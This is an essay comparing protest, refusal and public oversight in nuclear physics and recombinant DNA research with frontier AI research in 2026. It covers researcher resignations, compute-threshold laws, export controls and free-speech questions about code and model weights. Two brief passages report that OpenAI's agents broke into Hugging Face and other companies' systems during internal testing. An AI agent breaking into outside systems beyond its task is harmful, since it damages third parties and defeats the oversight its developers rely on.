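Rotblat's motives may have been more mixed than this account suggests. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports that his biographer Andrew Brown believes Rotblat was partly pushed out. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen, and the head of the British mission had diplomatic reasons for removing members who were not British. Brown also found that for some years after the war Rotblat taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic program.

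Whatever his reasons, Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which the Manhattan Project tested seven months later. It could hardly influence his colleagues, because they did not know why he had left. Wellerstein notes that the story became public only when Rotblat wrote about it in 1985. Rotblat himself switched to medical physics for the rest of his academic career.

AI companies have also tried to control what employees say after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take away shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

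Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic after three years of researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still had shares in OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but expected that the pressure to race would eventually make it do so.

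### What one departure costs a laboratory

According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon acknowledged that his resignation would not slow the race by itself. Many researchers take the same fact as a reason to stay. They argue that people should judge an action by the difference it makes, and that someone else would soon do nearly the same work. If both are true, a researcher who leaves gives up a great deal and achieves almost nothing.

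One can estimate how much it achieves. Suppose a researcher supplies a share s of a laboratory's yearly progress, the post stays empty for a fraction v of the year, and the successor is q times as productive. The laboratory loses the whole contribution while the post is empty, and afterwards only the difference between the two people. Its loss in the first year is

L = s × [v + (1 − v) × (1 − q)]

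In an example with invented figures, a researcher who supplies 0.1% of a laboratory's progress resigns and is replaced after three months by someone 90% as productive. Over the first year, the laboratory loses 0.1% × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1), or 0.0325%, of its progress. A year has 8,760 hours, so the resignation delays the laboratory by about three hours.

The result depends heavily on how scarce the researcher's skills are. If the researcher contributes 1% of the progress, the post stays empty for six months and the successor is half as productive, the delay is almost three days. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, so companies evidently believe that some people are hard to replace.

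The formula also counts only what one laboratory loses. The successor has usually left a job somewhere else, and the person who resigned may join a rival. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 over its neglect of safety and went to Anthropic "to do basically the same job", as Fortune (2024) put it. A safety researcher may resign precisely in order to do the same work elsewhere. But someone who wants to slow the development of more capable models achieves much less by moving to a competitor, and may even speed up the field if the competitor makes better use of their skills.

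Replaceability can also change quickly. Lovely argues that AI workers' power is near its peak because they are building systems that could do their own jobs. If such systems could fill a vacancy at once (v = 0) and work as well as the person who left (q = 1), the loss would disappear. No employer in 1944 could replace a physicist by running more machines. This difference from earlier science makes refusal a weaker means of restraint and gives researchers who intend to use their leverage a reason to do so soon.

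The largest omission is a resignation's effect on other people. Coxon's resignation set off discussions among employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as Anthropic, and some of them urged their executives to pause. This effect probably mattered more than the lost hours of work, though nobody can convert it into hours.

Other critics reject the first premise. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers to get him a job developing them and points out that if George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. If only consequences mattered, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored people's special responsibility for what they do themselves, as distinct from what others do. The law often takes a similar view. A getaway driver, for example,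 is not excused because the robbers had a second driver waiting.

Williams's argument applies only if the work is wrong. The driver knows that he is helping with a robbery, whereas an AI researcher may believe that the work is dangerous but that the world is safer if a careful company does it. A researcher who thinks the work is reckless can resign on principle without calculating how much that would delay it, but one who is unsure still has to consider what staying would achieve.

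### Warnings and who hears them

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago tried to prevent a surprise atomic attack on Japan. In a secret report, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they explained that they did not claim authority over national policy, but felt a duty to speak because they were a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. They argued that scientists had been able to disclaim responsibility for how people used their earlier discoveries, but that nuclear power was too dangerous for them to do so again. Physicists were claiming that their own field was a special case eleven years before AI had a name.

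They based their case on what would happen after the war. They argued that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years, perhaps three or four, because foreign physicists knew the basic facts and the Soviet Union probably had its own uranium. Only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and few countries would trust a government that had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. If the government thought no agreement was possible, they argued, it should still delay revealing the bomb, since the race would begin as soon as it did.

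The forecast proved good when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. But the report hardly reached the people who could act on it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that James Franck took it to Washington on June 12, where an aide falsely told him that the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, was away. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note criticizing the report for ignoring the lives that the bomb might save. Stimson may never have seen the report, and his advisory committee had already recommended, on June 1, using the bomb without warning. Szilard then circulated a petition that 69 people in Chicago and 67 at Oak Ridge signed, but neither Stimson nor President Truman saw it before Hiroshima.

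Because the report was secret, the committee could not at first appeal to anyone else, but it did so as soon as it could. The committee became the core of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which printed a censored version of the report in May 1946.

Rotblat also became influential only after he began to speak publicly. In 1955 he chaired the press conference for the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, and he later helped organize the meeting it called for. *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat, 2001) describes how 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. They expected to disagree, but they founded a permanent series of conferences.

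Participants in Pugwash meetings represented only themselves and met without journalists, so they could say things that official delegates could not. This worked only if both sides believed the group was independent. In 1960 the Soviet government wanted Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed the idea because it would have discredited the group in the West. Alexander Topchiev, the Soviet scientist who had delivered the request, later took him aside and thanked him for defeating it.

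Rotblat lists the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests as one of the agreements Pugwash worked toward. He was not a neutral judge of Pugwash's influence, and governments had their own reasons for signing. Still, the group kept scientists talking when official relations broke down, which a single public warning could not have done. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western researchers together in a similar way.

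Unlike Franck, Coxon reached a large audience. His post had more than 115 million views when he spoke to Axios the next day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Leike's very similar post in 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026, when he left Anthropic. Within two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and the independent senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. Lichtenberg attributes Coxon's larger audience mostly to timing, because by September most Americans opposed new data centers and were ready to hear bad news about AI. He also mentions the "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. This can happen whether the claim is true or false, so we cannot judge from the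 number of views whether Coxon was right.

Colleagues who stayed gave the best evidence for his post. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, said that Coxon was correct about how many of them feared human extinction, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his colleague Samuel Marks as saying that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. These statements are good evidence of what researchers believe but weaker evidence of the danger itself, because colleagues who have read the same papers and watched the same tests can make the same mistake.

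A warning is easier to use when outsiders can check it. At a meeting reported by Physics World, the astronomer Martin Rees said that nobody would have learned of the X-ray laser's failure if scientists had not told Congress. The United States had hoped the laser would destroy missiles, and legislators could ask whether it worked. Coxon mostly described a general danger, and a critic in Fortune (2026) complained that he did not tell the public what to do about it. Almost nobody read the Franck Report, which made a definite proposal. Coxon had millions of readers but asked mainly other researchers to act.

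David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned about three weeks after Coxon. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes a statement in which Robinson admitted that such resignations had become "something of a cliché". He thought companies needed a stronger culture of safety as well as new rules. As protest resignations become more common, each is likely to get less attention unless the researcher brings new facts, as Robinson may be able to do from his work on the safety reports.

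### Staying to make the work safer

People who stay at frontier companies often argue that if careful people left, less careful people would build the same systems. This is hard to combine with the argument that leaving achieves little because a successor would do nearly the same work, since staying would then achieve little too. Researchers who stay make the work safer only if they differ from their likely successors in a relevant way, such as being more willing to report a bad test result, and have enough influence for that difference to affect the work.

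The atomic bomb project offers some support for staying, since Bethe, an insider, checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But scientists with access to the government did not restrain the use of the bomb, which disappointed anyone who had stayed in the hope that they would. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence formed the panel that advised Stimson's committee on science. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they concluded that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender. They may have been right about Japan.

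Rotblat asked colleagues why they had not left when the German threat disappeared. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations were correct and wanted to debate the use of the bomb only after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives, and intended to oppose any further use once there was peace. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. All of them put off objecting until it was too late to affect the outcome. Rotblat had left, but Robert Wilson, who led a division at Los Alamos and stayed, was no less critical of himself. In the 1981 documentary *The Day After Trinity* he said he could not understand why he had not stopped working when Germany surrendered.

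Rotblat noticed when his reason for taking part no longer applied. An AI researcher who stays in order to build advanced AI before a less responsible company does will never reach that point, because there is always another company. Such a researcher can guard against Wilson's regret by deciding beforehand what would make them leave, for example if their company released a model against the advice of its own safety staff.

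Staying gives AI researchers more power in 2026 than it gave most physicists in 1945. Hubinger and Marks could criticize their employer in public and keep their access, whereas anyone at Los Alamos who had done so would have broken the law. Curi reports that researchers at OpenAI helped move the company from resisting regulation toward supporting some state bills. Its president, Greg Brockman, also canceled a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some of the researchers had openly criticized. Executives also had other reasons to change course, including public anger about safety incidents.

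Soon after Coxon resigned, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. The Irish Times reports that she encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". A coalition addresses the main weakness of individual dissent, which is that an employer can replace one researcher in three months. If a hundred threaten to leave together, the employer would have to replace them all at once.

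KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on October 1. Korbak had been the technical contact for outside researchers investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He said the company dismissed him over how he communicated with one of those groups, METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong. Balesni denied sharing company secrets, and Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. OpenAI said that all three had repeatedly broken rules on sensitive information, that the violations went beyond their work with outside evaluators, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns.

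Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company needs to protect secrets, and safety staff may break rules like anyone else. But the three warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing them, because employees who do not know what the offense was cannot be sure how to avoid it. Publishing the specific reasons, or letting an independent person review them, would reduce that fear, which gives the people best placed to make the work safer a strong incentive to keep quiet.

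### When a company refuses

A company can also refuse to help with a use that it thinks is wrong. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted guarantees that the Pentagon would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. In a leaked memo that Lovely quotes, Dario Amodei told employees that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analyzing data acquired in bulk. Officials can legally buy Americans' location records and other personal data from private sellers, and a model could combine them into profiles of millions of people, so a promise to obey the law would not have prevented the surveillance that Anthropic feared.

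Anthropic did not give way, and the administration designated it a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for companies tied to countries it considered adversaries. By the spring OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others had agreed to classified work for "any lawful use", although nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI had signed a letter against using their companies' models for domestic surveillance or autonomous killing. As with Maven, the refusal kept one company out but did not stop the work. The government still could not fully replace Anthropic, because it needed the unusual cybersecurity abilities of the company's Mythos model.

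The courts then reached different conclusions about the government's response. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that in August a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the September ruling still stood.

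The two rulings can both stand because the designations rest on different laws, but they treat refusal differently. The California ruling treated the designation as government punishment of a company for expressing its views. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's continuing ability to influence its models was a security risk, since a supplier that can change a model might interfere with it when the armed forces depend on it. This counted against Anthropic a kind of control that physicists never had over a published equation.

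## Public control through funding, review and law

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the use of Claude concerned a model that already existed. A government that wants to influence research has to act earlier. It can set conditions on funding, regulate experiments, restrict materials or control the resulting knowledge. It can also wait and regulate the products. American authorities have used all these controls on earlier sciences, and each has a rough counterpart in AI.

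| What the control acts on | Earlier case | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Grant conditions on recombinant DNA research, 1976 | Conditions on public grants and contracts |
| The experiment | Cambridge's ordinance on recombinant DNA, 1977 | Duties that begin when a training run passes a set size |
| Materials | The US government's monopoly on bomb materials, 1946 | Export licenses for advanced AI chips |
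| Knowledge | Automatic secrecy for nuclear information, 1946 | China's draft controls on exporting AI technology |
| The finished product | Approval of new drugs before sale | European rules for models on the market |

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 combined controls on materials and knowledge. As Aidinoff and Kaiser recount, the government's monopoly on bomb materials kept private companies out of nuclear power until Congress loosened it in 1954. The secrecy did little to stop the Soviet Union, and officials used it to silence critics at home. The critics' lawyers often could not see the information they needed.

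Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the closest AI counterpart to the nuclear monopoly, but they are much looser. Chips have far more peaceful uses than plutonium, and a government could hardly own them all without taking over much of the computer industry.

### How grants carried the NIH guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its guidelines on recombinant DNA in June 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, emphasized in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they were not regulations, which have more legal force. At first they applied only to NIH-funded researchers. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that the other federal agencies funding such work then agreed to require their own researchers to follow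 the guidelines.

The NIH guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which was little more than good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory for the most dangerous work. The researcher worked out which level an experiment needed. A committee at the researcher's institution then checked the plan, and in the early years an NIH office reviewed it too. If a laboratory broke the rules, NIH could cut off its funding.

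The threat of losing NIH funding also affected research that NIH did not pay for. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, explained in *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981) that a university with an NIH grant for recombinant DNA research had to follow the NIH guidelines in all its recombinant DNA projects, whoever funded them. NIH can still suspend or end such grants if an organization fails to comply, under *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, part of its current grants policy.

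Expert review caught at least one applicant who had not mentioned that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve poison. A member of NIH's advisory committee happened to know the species, and the committee turned the application down. By 1981 NIH knew of three violations of its guidelines, none of them dangerous. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the low number could mean either that researchers were following the guidelines or that nobody was finding the violations.

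NIH relaxed the rules as biologists came to think the risks were smaller than they had feared. By 1981 researchers could do about 85 percent of permitted experiments at the lowest level of containment. David Baltimore, who wanted society to leave the directions of research to scientists, proposed with a colleague that the guidelines become a voluntary code. But in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

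NIH had a conflict of interest throughout, because its main job was to promote the research it was now restraining. Fredrickson also regretted that the first version of the rules had no procedure for revising them. They stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years while the science advanced.

### The citizens of Cambridge

Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on recombinant DNA on the evening of the day NIH released its guidelines. Harvard was planning a special laboratory for this research. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that two weeks later the city council voted 5 to 4 to ask for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. The council also voted to set up a review board.

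In his letter setting up the board for the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of biologists because the dispute had begun among scientists, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken a view. He chose residents instead, including a nun, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a businessman who had once been mayor. The city's health commissioner chaired the board, which also included a doctor who specialized in infectious diseases.

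The board met twice a week that autumn. Researchers from Harvard and MIT explained what they wanted to do, and on other evenings scientists debated rival safety rules in front of the members. In February 1977 the council unanimously adopted the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). Laboratories had to follow the NIH guidelines and some additional rules, such as testing their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and trying to monitor whether the organisms were surviving in laboratory workers. The city banned the most hazardous class of experiments. It could fine violators $200 a day, a small sum for Harvard, but it could also close the laboratory.

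Within eight months, the city council had closed the largest gap in the NIH guidelines with an ordinance that covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, regardless of who funded it.

A nun and an engineer may not have been able to judge molecular biology, but they did not have to settle the scientific dispute to decide which precautions their neighbors should have. They started from the experts' rules and added to them. Fredrickson feared a "Balkanization" of research, with different rules in every town, and an escaped organism could spread beyond the town where it was being studied. These are good reasons for a national law, but Congress did not pass one.

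Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry. In a look back after fifty years, Cambridge Day says the debate led to the boom, and Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the clear rules and public trust that came out of it. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway, but the boom shows that strict local rules don't necessarily drive research away.

A city would find it harder to do this with AI. It could inspect a data center, but the company could train its next model elsewhere, and people in the city would still be exposed to that model. Sullivan's way of choosing a board would be easier to apply to AI, since AI researchers also disagree about the hazards and many have a financial interest in continuing their work.

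### Why industry complied only voluntarily

NIH had no funding to withhold from companies that paid for their own research. In its draft environmental statement of September 1976, NIH listed federal regulation of all recombinant DNA research as one alternative to its guidelines. In 1977, a committee of federal agencies found that no existing law or combination of laws clearly covered all such research, and it recommended a new law.

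Members of Congress introduced twelve bills on recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978. Some would have licensed laboratories, and one proposal would have halted all the research until its risks were assessed. None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Scientists lobbied hard against the strictest provisions, and they had new evidence that the weakened bacteria used in most laboratories were very unlikely to cause an epidemic. A senator's 1980 bill that would only have required companies to notify the government of their work also failed.

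The government therefore asked companies to comply voluntarily. A company could register its projects with NIH and ask permission before growing more than ten liters of engineered bacteria. The Department of Commerce's *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* confirmed that the guidelines had no legal effect on private research. The department offered to process patent applications faster for inventors who certified that they had followed the guidelines.

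Companies had other reasons to comply. They hoped to avoid legislation, and if an engineered organism injured someone, a court would probably use the guidelines to judge whether the company had been negligent. But NIH could not punish companies that broke the rules, and companies could withhold information as a trade secret. The advisory committee began reviewing industrial applications in September 1979 but had no expert on large-scale fermentation until January 1981.

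The committee knew that voluntary compliance was a weak arrangement. In May 1979 it had voted 9 to 6, with six abstentions, in favor of making the guidelines mandatory for institutions without NIH funding, but the responsible cabinet secretary kept the plan voluntary. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because NIH was approving projects it had no authority over. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies were breaking the rules, but there was so little monitoring that it might have missed violations.

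The Cambridge city council regulated DNA work rather than relying on voluntary restraint. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reports that the council revived its citizens' board to examine commercial production. The council extended its rules the following April. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* quotes Councilor Sandra Graham as saying "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves".

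### Patients, volunteers and pathogens

For decades, American health officials studied untreated syphilis in Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them the truth. After the study became public, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974 to protect human research subjects. Federally funded researchers now need approval from a review board before they experiment on people, and at least one board member must represent nonscientific concerns. The board checks that participants give informed consent and that the likely benefits justify the risks.

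Companies that test drugs must go through similar review even if they take no public money, because the Food and Drug Administration requires it for the trials it regulates. Technology companies have no equivalent agency. For a study published in 2014, Facebook changed what nearly 700,000 users saw in their feeds, without their specific consent, to learn whether it affected their moods. A university board decided that it did not need to review the work because Facebook had run the experiment itself. Aidinoff and Kaiser add that the federal rules fit AI badly even where they apply, since few people have agreed to let anyone train a model on their medical records or photographs.

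The newest American rules on dangerous biology also rely mainly on funding. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced them on July 28. They prohibit federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) defines as research that enhances a biological agent in ways that make it more dangerous. The ban covers seven kinds of result, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and includes mirror organisms.

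Earlier rules focused on listed pathogens, but the new ones can apply to any biological agent. Institutions must check all their life-science research, and a new independent body will review doubtful cases. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) lists the penalties, which include loss of federal funding for up to five years.

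A broad definition covers dangers that nobody thought to list, but it leaves researchers less sure what is allowed. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that this worries even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight. He thinks the US policy on high-risk pathogen research could prove too loose or too strict in practice. About half of the 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

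The administration also wants to control privately funded work, but needs Congress to pass a law. Fifty years after the first guidelines, funding is still the main way American officials control dangerous biology. The policy also mostly excludes purely computational research. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, notes that the White House will only convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that combine biology and AI.

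### The argument from company ownership

An article in Harvard International Review describes ownership as a key difference between AI now and genetics in 1975, when university scientists did much of the work. This difference could support an argument that AI is a special case. Companies pay for frontier AI research, so officials cannot threaten to withdraw a grant. Owners also choose the direction of the research, so it lacks the judgment by peers that Polanyi thought kept science on course.

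The point about grants is correct, so governments cannot simply copy the NIH guidelines for AI. A government can put conditions in its contracts with AI companies, but it can also use those contracts to seek fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The same problem arose in genetics as soon as companies took up the new methods. It is greater in AI because companies do the most advanced work, not just the manufacturing.

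Governments can also control privately owned research. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid and killed more than a hundred people. No law had required it to test the mixture for safety. Congress passed one the next year, and since 1962 companies have also had to show that a new drug works. They must submit their plans to the FDA before they first test a drug on people. These rules apply whether or not a company receives public grants. When drug companies began to use recombinant DNA, the FDA decided to treat each resulting drug as new, even if it was identical to one already on sale.

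Industrial chemistry is similar. Under a 1976 law, American companies must notify the Environmental Protection Agency before they manufacture a new chemical, although small quantities for research are exempt. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit commercial plants to check that nobody is diverting dangerous chemicals.

Companies have always chosen the direction of their own research. Drug companies, for example, decide which diseases to work on, and regulators ask only for evidence about the resulting drugs. If companies neglect something the public needs, governments can offer them financial incentives to work on it. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gives companies tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales for developing drugs for rare diseases. A government could similarly subsidize neglected AI safety research.

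Public institutions can also restrict their own research. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) describes "civil clauses", by which research institutions commit themselves to peaceful work. The founding convention of CERN, the European physics laboratory, excludes work for military requirements. But public institutions can reconsider such commitments. In 2024 the directors of DESY, a German research center, began to discuss whether to allow military research there.

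Private ownership therefore changes how officials can control research more than whether they can. They need a law where a grant condition was once enough, and Congress never passed one for recombinant DNA. Drug law is one possible precedent, but it mostly applies once a company wants to test a drug on people or sell it, because a new compound in storage endangers almost nobody outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, broke into other companies' systems during an internal test, so the closer precedent for unreleased models is the Cambridge ordinance, which set conditions on the experiment itself.

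### When AI law begins to apply

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is closer to drug law. It exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. These exemptions protect university laboratories well, but they also leave a company considerable freedom with a powerful model that it uses only internally.

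The largest models are a partial exception. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, which may be before training ends. Once the model is on the market, the developer must test it for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

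California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so the law covers some of what the European exemption leaves out.

A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. For a standard language model it is roughly

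C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below California's.

Lawmakers like to regulate models by the number of operations used to train them because the number is easy to calculate and the threshold exempts small laboratories. Few professors could afford 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold works as a research exemption based on size instead of purpose. But the number of operations is a poor measure of what a model can do. In the December 2026 post that criticized limits based on perplexity, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that his company had used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models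 it released that year. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. If California counts operations in the same way, its definition of a frontier model excludes them.

The gap will grow if training keeps getting more efficient. If developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach a given level of ability, a level that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and a model at that level would escape both thresholds. NIH relaxed its rules because biologists had learned that the danger was smaller, whereas a fixed threshold gets looser as engineers become more skilled, even if the danger is growing. The European Commission's rule is easier to keep current because the Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model below it because of its capabilities. Somebody still has to notice the capable models that fall below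 the threshold.

### Promises, export licenses and a lawsuit

The US government has returned to voluntary compliance. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work without these standards to check against.

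King's 1980 complaint applies here too, since auditors can approve a company while nobody has the power to stop it. But the promises could gain some legal force. A court could use the new standards to judge whether a company had been negligent, much as the Office of Technology Assessment expected courts to use the NIH guidelines. And if a company falsely claims in public to meet the standards, the Federal Trade Commission can treat the claim as deceptive.

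China has proposed controls on knowledge in draft rules of October 16, 2026, which cover the export of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but could still let foreigners use it through a website or app. Technology already public through research papers or open-source releases would be exempt.

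China's draft sensibly exempts published research, since no license can recall a paper that people have already read. American export rules generally exclude it too. The Atomic Energy Act was stricter, because its automatic secrecy covered even discoveries made outside the government. The Chinese draft gives officials more control over what companies keep private. A company might therefore publish early to avoid needing a license, but the draft partly prevents this by requiring a simplified license for new open-source exports.

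On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal, in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

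Biologists faced something similar in May 1977, when the environmental group Friends of the Earth asked a court to stop all recombinant DNA research. Another plaintiff tried to block an experiment meant to measure the risks of this research. Both sued the National Institutes of Health (NIH) under a law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their actions. In March 1978, the judge in the second case let the experiment proceed after finding that NIH had taken a "hard look" at the consequences.

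That judge had to decide only whether an agency had done the required analysis. The plaintiffs in San Francisco are asking for a much harder decision, because a judge would have to weigh the benefits of frontier AI against a disputed risk of catastrophe, with little guidance from legislators. If their suit succeeds, it will bind private companies, which a suit against a funding agency could not do. But if executives' warnings are used against them, other executives may conclude that it is safer to say nothing, although the public needs those warnings to decide what it wants.

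### Whether code is speech

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech provides a legal argument for free inquiry. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment found that no court had ruled on whether scientists have a constitutional right to do research. It expected the answer to depend on what the government tried to restrict.

Scientists would be almost entirely free to think, speak and write. The government could regulate experiments because they are actions, but a court might give them some protection because scientists need them to find something to say. If it did, officials would need a compelling reason, such as public health, and would have to show that no milder rule would work. Believing that people should not know certain things would not be enough. Products would get much less protection because Congress needs only a rational purpose to regulate commerce.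 The government may also decline to pay for research, which helps explain why American officials have relied so heavily on grants.

Computer code is hard to place in this scheme because people can both read it and run it. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export license. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licensing system violated his freedom of speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never did, because the government relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* in 2000, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

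The government can sometimes restrict code even when it is protected as speech. In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting it online. The judges reasoned that the order was aimed at what the program did when someone ran it, not at any idea it expressed.

By this reasoning, an American researcher has the strongest protection when writing a paper about a training method, and nearly as much when publishing the source code, at least if other people can learn from reading it. Running the code on thousands of chips to train a model looks much more like an experiment or a manufacturing process, so a safety rule for large training runs would probably survive a legal challenge if officials applied it regardless of what the researchers hoped to learn or say.

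Publishing a model's weights is the least settled case. People can't read a model's billions of weights the way programmers read source code, so the reasoning in *Junger* applies poorly to them. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, and a ban on releasing them would stop some of that research. A court might treat weights like the DVD program and ask what people can do with them. The government would then have a stronger case for restricting the release of a model that can help design pathogens than for restricting one that only writes poems.

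Companies can also use the First Amendment to challenge rules that compel speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. An AI company might similarly object to being required to publish its views on catastrophic risk. It would have a weaker objection to reporting plain facts, such as the number of operations in a training run or the date of a security breach.

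## Whether what is being built sets AI research apart

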